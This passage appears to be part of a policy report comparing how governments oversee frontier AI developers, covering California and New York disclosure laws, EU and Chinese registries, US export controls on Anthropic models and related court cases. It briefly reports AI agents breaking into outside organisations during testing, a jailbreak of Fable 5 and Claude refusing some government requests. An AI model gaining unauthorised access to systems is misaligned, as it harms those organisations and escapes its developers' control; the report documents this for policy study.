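SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law, but its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk requires somebody to judge a developer's statements. The RAISE Act copies the ban. Both laws also forbid large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The wording appears to cover misleading interviews and advertisements, because it is not limited to official filings.

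Good faith is a defence only if the statement was also reasonable, so a company that had ignored obvious evidence in its own test results would not be protected, even if it was sincere. A court would decide whether the statement was false, whether the error was material and whether the defence applied. The emergency office and DIGIT can pass on their suspicions, but they cannot decide these questions.

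Detecting a false statement is the harder problem. Outsiders can repeat a developer's tests only on a released model, and the summaries officials receive of the risks from internal use do not include the underlying test records. The EPA could compare factories' reports with readings from its own air monitors, but California's emergency office has no comparable measurements of AI models.

SB 53 relies partly on employees to fill this gap. It protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could ask for it. Illinois will require regular outside audits from 2028, which would depend less on employees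 coming forward.

SB 53 also addresses how hard it is for outsiders to tell which developers it covers. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update its definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify that the law covers a model.

### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a database of AI systems used for sensitive purposes in fields such as education, law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure. Registration depends on a system's use rather than the power of its underlying model, so a frontier model is included only as part of a system used for one of these purposes. The EU has separate powers over general-purpose models. In 2026 it postponed the main duties for systems used for these sensitive purposes, including registration, to December 2027.

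The public will be able to read most entries in the database, although those on policing and migration go into a closed section. A student whose school uses an AI system to mark exams, for example, could look up who supplied it and what the supplier says it is for. McKernon and colleagues describe the database as mainly a contact directory. Other parts of the act contain the demanding rules, including those on risk assessment, training data and security.

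The student could not learn from an entry whether the system marks fairly. Providers write their own entries, and for many of these uses they also assess their own compliance. The database can still help a regulator find the company responsible and ask for its technical records, but those records are checked for accuracy elsewhere.

### China's filings and the line with prior approval

China's rules apply to algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to those that generate new content. Under the rules that McKernon and colleagues describe, a provider submits its name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. Because a company can launch before it files, the system is a registry, however closely officials read the filings.

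China applies a stricter process to public chatbots. Its 2023 rules require a security assessment as well as a filing, and in practice providers wait for regulators to clear a service before opening it to the public. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie Bot chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after the authorities gave permission. The filing is in effect a form of prior approval, much as pesticide "registration" is in the United States.

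The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes the names of the generative AI services that have completed the process. People can check whether a chatbot is on the list, but they cannot read the full self-assessment or the test results behind the decision. Officials can more easily detect a false filing than their counterparts in California, because they can test a service before they clear it.

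However, their tests measure something different from what concerns American legislators. McKernon and colleagues say that China designed its registry mainly to manage AI's effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption. A chatbot can satisfy an examiner by refusing politically sensitive questions and still have dangerous skills in biology or hacking.

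## Bodies that judge frontier AI models and developers

Chinese officials decide whether a developer may release a chatbot to the public. No American or European law gives officials a general power like this over frontier models. But in June 2026 a letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. The European Commission can now also require a developer to withdraw a model. Several American proposals would have a specialist body test models before release.

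### The case for licensing

Anderljung and colleagues compared three ways to make developers meet safety standards. Companies could certify themselves against voluntary standards. A supervisory authority could investigate breaches, name the companies responsible, fine them and, in the worst cases, shut them out of the market. Governments could also require developers to have a licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps to train one.

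The main argument for a licence is that a model can spread before any authority has finished investigating a breach. In February 2023, for example, Meta let researchers apply for the weights (the trained parameters) of its LLaMA model. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms.

A licence to release a model would resemble the approval a new drug needs before sale. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that this would be enough for models that could cause large-scale harm, because thieves can steal a model before its release and developers often use it internally first. They therefore also considered licences for development, which could require good security and a risk assessment before training begins. American law already has such rules for some other hazardous work. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people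 who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

Anderljung and colleagues also sketched how a risk assessment could determine what happens to a model. If severe harm was very unlikely, the developer could release the model without extra restrictions. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer could release it but would have to guard the weights and watch for new dangers, perhaps for 12 months. A model with some dangerous uses would need safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If nobody could reliably reduce the severe risks, the model would stay unreleased. In the imaginary case of Larch 4, an office that noticed how little Larch had tested the model would probably treat the results as inconclusive and allow a restricted release.

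This scheme depends on tests that can tell the groups apart. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to invest in standards and tests first, because rules written too early could become fixed while the technology changed. Three years later, in July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* found that there was still no settled science of assessing frontier models. Models change between tests, and published results often omit their uncertainty. A licensing office set up now would have to use these tests or wait for better ones while developers kept releasing models.

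### The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Commission's AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Developers can release the most capable models without permission, but they must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and it can fine a company that supplies misleading ones. If the documents are not enough, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

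The Commission therefore adjudicates after the fact. It can fine a company itself, and the company can then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. In California and New York, only a court can impose the main penalties.

The Commission's first cases concern what AI agents did while their developers tested them. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, as described in the previous section. In the other, a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report.

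On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could open formal proceedings that month, though Faisal, citing Bloomberg, writes that the decision may slip into January. The Commission has not yet found that either company broke the law.

The Commission may not have the power to do so in these cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the act covers the incidents at all. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had not released its research model, but the systems the agents broke into were real. If the exclusion applies, the Commission can judge the models that companies sell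 but not some of the most dangerous experiments that produce them.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

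The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, calls this an "is informed" letter. The bureau uses it to notify one company privately that a particular kind of export now requires a licence. It has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). It had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

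#### The standard

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter cited. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other requires an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground specifies a test score, a capability or a level of harm that makes a model too dangerous for foreigners to use.

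The letter did little to fill this gap. It did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. It also covered foreigners from every country, although the second ground concerns only specified countries. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government had a plausible legal framework but called the letter "standardless".

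The department also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. A user in Canada who asks Fable a question receives an answer, but the model stays on the company's servers. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it.

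#### The published reasons

The government published neither the letter nor its assessment of the models. Reuters obtained a copy of the letter and reported on 15 June that its stated concern was misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia (Kim 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). Bloomberg published the letter the next day.

Accounts of the reason for the directive differ. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. It said it had watched a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws, all of which were already known and could be found by other public models. According to Rozenshtein's summary,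 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, claimed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the government's evidence. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but its objection to the standard is fair. No developer can yet block every jailbreak, so if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, hardly any new model could stay on the market. The government may have had good reason not to publish details of a hacking technique, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis to the government's concern about foreign intelligence services. An independent reviewer could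 have examined the evidence in private, but the procedure did not provide for one.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. No other department had formally reviewed the letter, and Kessler said none had to, according to S&P Global (2026).

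According to Anthropic, the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Soon after the release, new information led officials to restrict the model. A body that approves models before release would also need a way to reopen its decisions, because users and researchers will keep finding flaws that the examiners missed.

#### The appeal

Anthropic could apparently have appealed. Under *Part 756* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, anyone directly harmed by one of the bureau's actions has 45 days to appeal, and the listed exceptions do not include "is informed" letters. However, the appeal would have gone to Under Secretary Kessler. To grant it, he or an official he chose would have had to overrule a letter signed by his superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The restriction would normally have stayed in force during the appeal, and the decision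 would have been final within the department.

The courts offered only limited help. The U.S. Code exempts most decisions under the 2018 export control law from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the judicial review sections that companies ordinarily use to challenge a federal agency. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued anyway, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. It asked a federal court to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so no judge ruled on its argument.

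After negotiations, the department let a group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

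These promises resemble the conditions on a licence, but no published rule specified what Anthropic had to offer, or what another developer would have to offer in the same position. It is also unclear why the government acted against only one company. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. A published standard would have made it easier to tell whether the decision was based on security or politics.

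The episode does show how quickly an adjudicator can act when it does not have to publish a standard or hold a hearing. The models were offline within hours of the letter. The Commission, which has to follow a set procedure, had still not opened formal cases by early December over incidents from the summer. If a model were helping someone attack a power grid, a delay of several months would be unacceptable. An emergency power could provide the same speed with better safeguards if each decision expired after a few weeks unless an independent body confirmed it.

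### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which created a much gentler process. The order requires agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and helps protect military networks, then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

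A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer also works with officials to choose those partners, which might include companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models, so formally the government only tests and advises.

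The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that such a process could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to join, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. The order does not define the term. The tests also concern hacking, so a model with dangerous knowledge of biology but ordinary hacking skills might never qualify for review.

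Keeping the tests classified makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them, and avoids showing attackers what the model can do. It also means few people can notice a bad test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres assess the tests, because these centres already do secure work for the government and do not depend on AI developers for money.

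The June restrictions made it riskier for developers to refuse a "voluntary" review. At the House hearing, a member asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if a company did not follow the order's process. Before releasing its Sol model, OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request, though the company considered the demands excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

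Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework for these reviews, but in October the administration had still not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

"De facto" fairly describes the pressure on developers, who may lawfully release a model without taking part but then risk a letter like Anthropic's. The arrangement still lacks much of what makes a licence useful to the public. People outside the process cannot read the criteria or find out whether a particular model passed, and a cooperating developer has no formal approval to show a court if officials later change their minds.

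### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028.

An audit is well suited to judging conduct because the auditor can compare a company's written promises with dated records of what its staff did. Outsiders who read only the published framework cannot make that comparison. But an annual audit is a poor way to stop a dangerous release, since a developer could train, release and replace a model between audits. An auditor's criticism also has no effect unless the company or a public enforcer acts on it, and public enforcers do not always act, as the FDA's handling of overdue trial results shows.

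### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Developers' complaints about ad hoc decisions increased interest in a permanent body. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation funded by American brokerage firms, and it writes and enforces rules for them under the SEC's supervision. It can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and they can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

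Hassabis wants a board of independent technical experts to review AI models. Industry would pay for its staff and computing power, and the board would develop its tests with government agencies and national laboratories. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the board would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

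This condition could mean two different things. If a developer only has to submit its model and wait 30 days, it may release the model whatever the results, and the body is a tester. If the model has to pass, the body is a licensing authority. A law that creates the body would need to settle which meaning applies and who decides when the voluntary stage has "proved itself", since developers that dislike the results would have a reason to prolong that stage.

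Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. In July the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and the president had not yet seen it. According to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, it was unclear what the regulator would test, who would fund it and what the SEC would do. Most of the SEC's experience is with securities markets, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies at the time.

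The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis's plan. Their support suggests that large developers can accept testing before release if they know the rules in advance, although they may also expect some influence over an industry-funded body.

The comparison with FINRA has limits. FINRA's examiners can check a broker's trading records against settled rules, such as a ban on trading without a customer's permission. AI examiners would have to invent many of their tests and revise them for each generation of models. They would also hold, or at least have access to, unreleased models from every major developer, which would make the body a prime target for foreign spies. Today each company decides what access to give evaluators, usually for one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that without guaranteed access, an independent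 body could evaluate only what developers allowed it to see.

### Bills in Congress

Executive Order 14409 cannot make these reviews mandatory, so a federal licensing body would need a new law. Senator Mark Warner has proposed an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release, compared with a maximum of 30 days under the executive order. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the board would have too much authority. The board would be a tester if it had only early access, and an adjudicator if it could also delay a release or demand changes.

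The House's FRONTIER Act dates from July 2026, and a revision that Representative Lori Trahan proposed in November adds corrective orders, which require a company to fix a specific fault. Issuing one is a form of adjudication because an official must decide that something is wrong, but other releases can go ahead without waiting for approval. For a regulator with few examiners, this may be more manageable than licensing every model, provided the regulator learns of the fault in time.

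Cruz has also been negotiating a bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The talks had stalled by late September, and Cruz acknowledged that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that lets states add stricter rules. They argued that disclosure would keep falling short without binding standards, and cited the summer's incidents with AI agents.

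In its statement on the June letter, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is set out in statute, transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive had called for such a power a few days earlier, with outside assessments and protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's dispute over the letter is therefore about the standard and the procedure, not about whether officials should have the power at all.

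### Comparing the bodies by the five steps

The table covers the main systems for which enough of the design is known. It includes California and New York because their laws leave judgement to the courts.

| Body or system | Duty to file | Checking | Publication | Judgement | Sanction | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents on request, and reports of serious incidents | Commission staff or appointed experts | Developers publish a summary of training data; most other filings are confidential | Commission, with review by the EU's Court of Justice | Fine, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Adjudicator, after the fact |
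| US Commerce Department's export controls | Licence application, once the department requires one | Commerce Department | Neither the June letter nor the assessment | Commerce Department, with an internal appeal | Loss of the right to serve foreign users | Adjudicator |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | None; developers volunteer | NSA and other agencies | Tests are classified and the framework is unpublished | NSA director decides which models are covered | None in the order, but export controls are a threat | Tests and advises |
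| FINRA-style body (proposed) | Voluntary at first, then compulsory | Independent technical experts | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided, beyond barring models that skip the review | Tests and advises; adjudicator if models have to pass |
| California and New York disclosure laws | Risk summaries and incident reports | State offices, with little power to verify | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | A court, after the Attorney General sues | Fine of up to $1 million for a first violation | Leaves judgement to courts |

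## Legal exposure of each kind of body

No judge ruled on the government's June letter to Anthropic, so lawyers must infer the limits on AI oversight bodies mostly from other cases. Many of these concern older subjects, such as campaign donations and boiler parts, though one concerns Anthropic.

A registry issues no rulings that a company could ask a court to overturn, but in the United States a company can still challenge the duty to file. The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and a law that makes a company publish something compels it to speak.

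### The duty to report facts

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the main Supreme Court case on compelled business disclosures, the Court held that a state can make a business give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services. The requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Ohio had disciplined a lawyer whose advertisement told women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Governments usually pass the *Zauderer* test, and some appeals courts have extended it to disclosures that serve other purposes, such as showing where meat comes from.

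The Court limited the rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The justices found, by five votes to four, that the notice was not about the clinics' own services and that abortion was a controversial subject. They also rejected a separate notice for unlicensed clinics as too burdensome, since a billboard reading "Choose Life" might have had to carry a 29-word official statement in as many as 13 languages.

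Campaign finance registers have to pass a stricter test than Zauderer's. The government must show a substantial relation between the disclosure and an important public interest. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that publishing donations informs voters, deters corruption and helps officials detect illegal gifts. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court struck down limits on companies' election spending, but eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules because disclosure does not prevent anyone from speaking.

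A court can strike down a registration requirement even if the register is confidential. California used to make charities file the names of their major donors with the state, which promised not to publish them. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in 2021, partly because officials rarely used the lists to investigate fraud. The state had also mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential filings online. An AI registry that collected sensitive filings but rarely used them would be open to a similar objection, although a model's test results have less to do with the First Amendment than a donor's identity does.

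A lawsuit by the developer xAI is now testing how these rules apply to AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary includes the data's approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Lawfare. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

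In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win but not a likelihood, according to MLex (2026). He also faulted the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. A developer that could point to a particular secret it would lose might do better. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, has sided with California and urged the appeals court to apply a relaxed test to accurate information about commercial products. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

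### The duty to state opinions about risk

A registry is much less legally secure when it requires companies to make judgements on contested subjects. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they moderated posts, including whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found these parts of the law probably unconstitutional. The judges reasoned that a company takes a position on a political question when it describes a post as hate speech, so the law required companies to report more than commercial facts. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce those parts.

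In November 2026, the same court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The Central District of California had refused to block either of the two disclosure laws in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. A company can measure how much fuel it burned last year, but it can only forecast its future losses from climate change, which depend partly on what governments do.

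This distinction is relevant to SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If Larch, the imaginary developer, reports that its model answered 31 per cent of 200 questions in one attempt without tools, it is stating a fact about its own product. The date of an incident and the amount of computing power used in training are also facts of this kind. Larch's summary of its catastrophic risks is closer to the climate risk reports, because experts disagree about how likely such harm is and how to measure it.

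California could reply that SB 53 lets developers describe their own methods in their own words, whereas AB 587 made companies report on categories the state had chosen. It could also argue that a company's safety procedures are facts even if the risks are disputed. Those are reasonable arguments, but a legislature that wants its registry to withstand a legal challenge would require the facts and the risk assessments in separate sections of the law, so that one could survive if a court struck down the other.

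### Trade secrets and evidence

When a registry publishes a company's valuable information, the company can argue that the government has taken its property. The Supreme Court considered this claim in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned safety data that pesticide makers had filed with the EPA. From 1972 to 1978, federal law guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets in these filings, and the Court ruled that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data from those years. But companies that filed after 1978 knew that the EPA could disclose their health and safety data, and had accepted this as a condition of selling a pesticide. An AI registry should therefore tell developers which fields it will publish before they file.

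Advance notice of disclosure may not defeat a takings claim over a company's most valuable secrets. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed officials to publish the lists if that might protect public health. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked the law as an uncompensated taking. A developer could make the same argument against disclosing its training methods, especially if publishing a test score would give the public most of the same benefit.

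Companies can also sue to stop an agency from releasing confidential filings, as Arkema did over its chemical notices. The European Union protects trade secrets too. In 2022 its Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the public access to registers of companies' real owners, because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. Developers report their owners in New York's registration statement, but the state has to publish only a list of filers.

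A filing can become evidence against the company that made it. American courts generally let a plaintiff use an opponent's own statements, and companies have no right to withhold documents because they are incriminating. If Larch reported a near miss in March and a similar failure injured people in June, the injured people's lawyers would use the March report to show that Larch knew about the danger. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but a plaintiff might still get Larch's copy through a lawsuit.

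The risk that plaintiffs will use incident reports in court gives developers a reason to report as little as possible. Congress reduced this risk for hospitals, which must report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices. Private plaintiffs generally cannot use such a report in court unless the hospital knew it was false. An AI registry could protect its incident reports in the same way while leaving plaintiffs free to prove the underlying facts from other records.

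### Prior restraint and whether a model is speech

Prior approval raises a larger First Amendment problem if releasing a model counts as speech. It could then be a prior restraint, which is an order or licensing rule that stops people from speaking at all, and American courts rarely allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's warnings about national security. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which set conditions for film censors, is sometimes relevant to licensing. Under *Freedman*, a censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban and prove that the law does not protect the film. A body that needed months to test a model would struggle to decide quickly enough.

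The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's release is speech. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged rules that required a licence to export encryption software. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that source code can be speech and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for copying DVDs was partly speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the program did.

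A frontier model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning, so they seem less likely than source code to count as protected speech. But researchers publish weights to share their work, and users can argue that they have a right to receive a model's answers. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A licence that depends on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen probably has a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge, but one that depends on a model's political answers would face the objections that led courts to strike down Ohio's false-statement law.

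### Reasons, juries and dismissals

Federal adjudicators also have to defend their reasoning. Courts can overturn an "arbitrary and capricious" decision, for example one that ignores an important problem or contradicts the evidence. The EPA's failed asbestos ban shows how much analysis judges can demand when a statute sets difficult conditions. Since 2024 courts have stopped deferring to agencies on the meaning of unclear laws, although Congress can still expressly leave a question to them. A federal AI licensing law therefore needs to state which judgements it leaves to the examiners.

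A regulator may need a jury trial to impose a fine. The SEC had its own judge decide a fraud case against George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and ordered a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he was entitled to a jury trial in federal court, because the penalty was meant to punish him and the charge closely resembled fraud claims that juries have decided for centuries. The same rule would probably apply to an AI regulator that tried to fine a developer for lying about its test results.

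An agency is more likely to be able to impose a fine for a late filing without a jury trial, because the fine enforces a duty that only the statute creates. The jury right that Jarkesy relied on does not apply to state governments, so the ruling does not prevent New York's DIGIT from imposing its $1,000-a-day penalties. The European Commission can also fine companies without a jury trial.

Members of federal commissions have also lost much of their protection from dismissal. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could remove Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The 6–3 ruling overturned a 1935 precedent, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court made an exception for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, according to World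 Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (2026). Congress can still give AI commissioners fixed terms and reserve seats for both parties. But it probably cannot bar a president from dismissing them over a decision, and a company could challenge a law that did so.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and two courts later disagreed about whether this was lawful. US defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models under contracts that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

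On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the models, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth issued the formal designation under two statutes. Only the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals can hear challenges to designations under one of them, so Anthropic brought two cases.

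#### The ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. The statute in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read it as covering covert attacks, not suppliers that openly insist on contract terms.

Lin also found the department's reasons thin and probably invented to justify a decision it had already made. The department gave those reasons in a four-page memorandum, written one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. The memorandum's author, Emil Michael, was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and the department's rules assigned the risk assessment to a different official. The day after the designation became final, Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its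 public criticism and denied it a fair procedure. She added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

#### The ruling for the Pentagon

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work as intended.

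The majority thought that a manipulator need not have a bad motive. According to CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, Anthropic's actions mattered, "not *why*" it took them (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to address deceptive and hostile acts.

#### Why the courts disagreed

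The different wording of the two statutes explains part of the conflict, but both courts also ruled on the First Amendment. Lin saw retaliation for speech, whereas the D.C. majority saw a customer rejecting a supplier that would not accept an essential term. The majority also deferred more to the department on national security.

The rulings give different impressions of the danger. At the D.C. hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called AI a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. She also found that Anthropic could not reach its models once they were running on national security systems. The government repeatedly cited one set of refused requests that came from a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version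 of Claude.

In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

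Both laws govern government purchasing, so neither case decides whether officials can keep a model off the open market. But the cases show the danger of a broad statutory definition. If an AI law let officials act against any developer that might "manipulate" its product, judges could uphold a decision that the developer could not have foreseen.

### Wrong or missing decisions by public bodies

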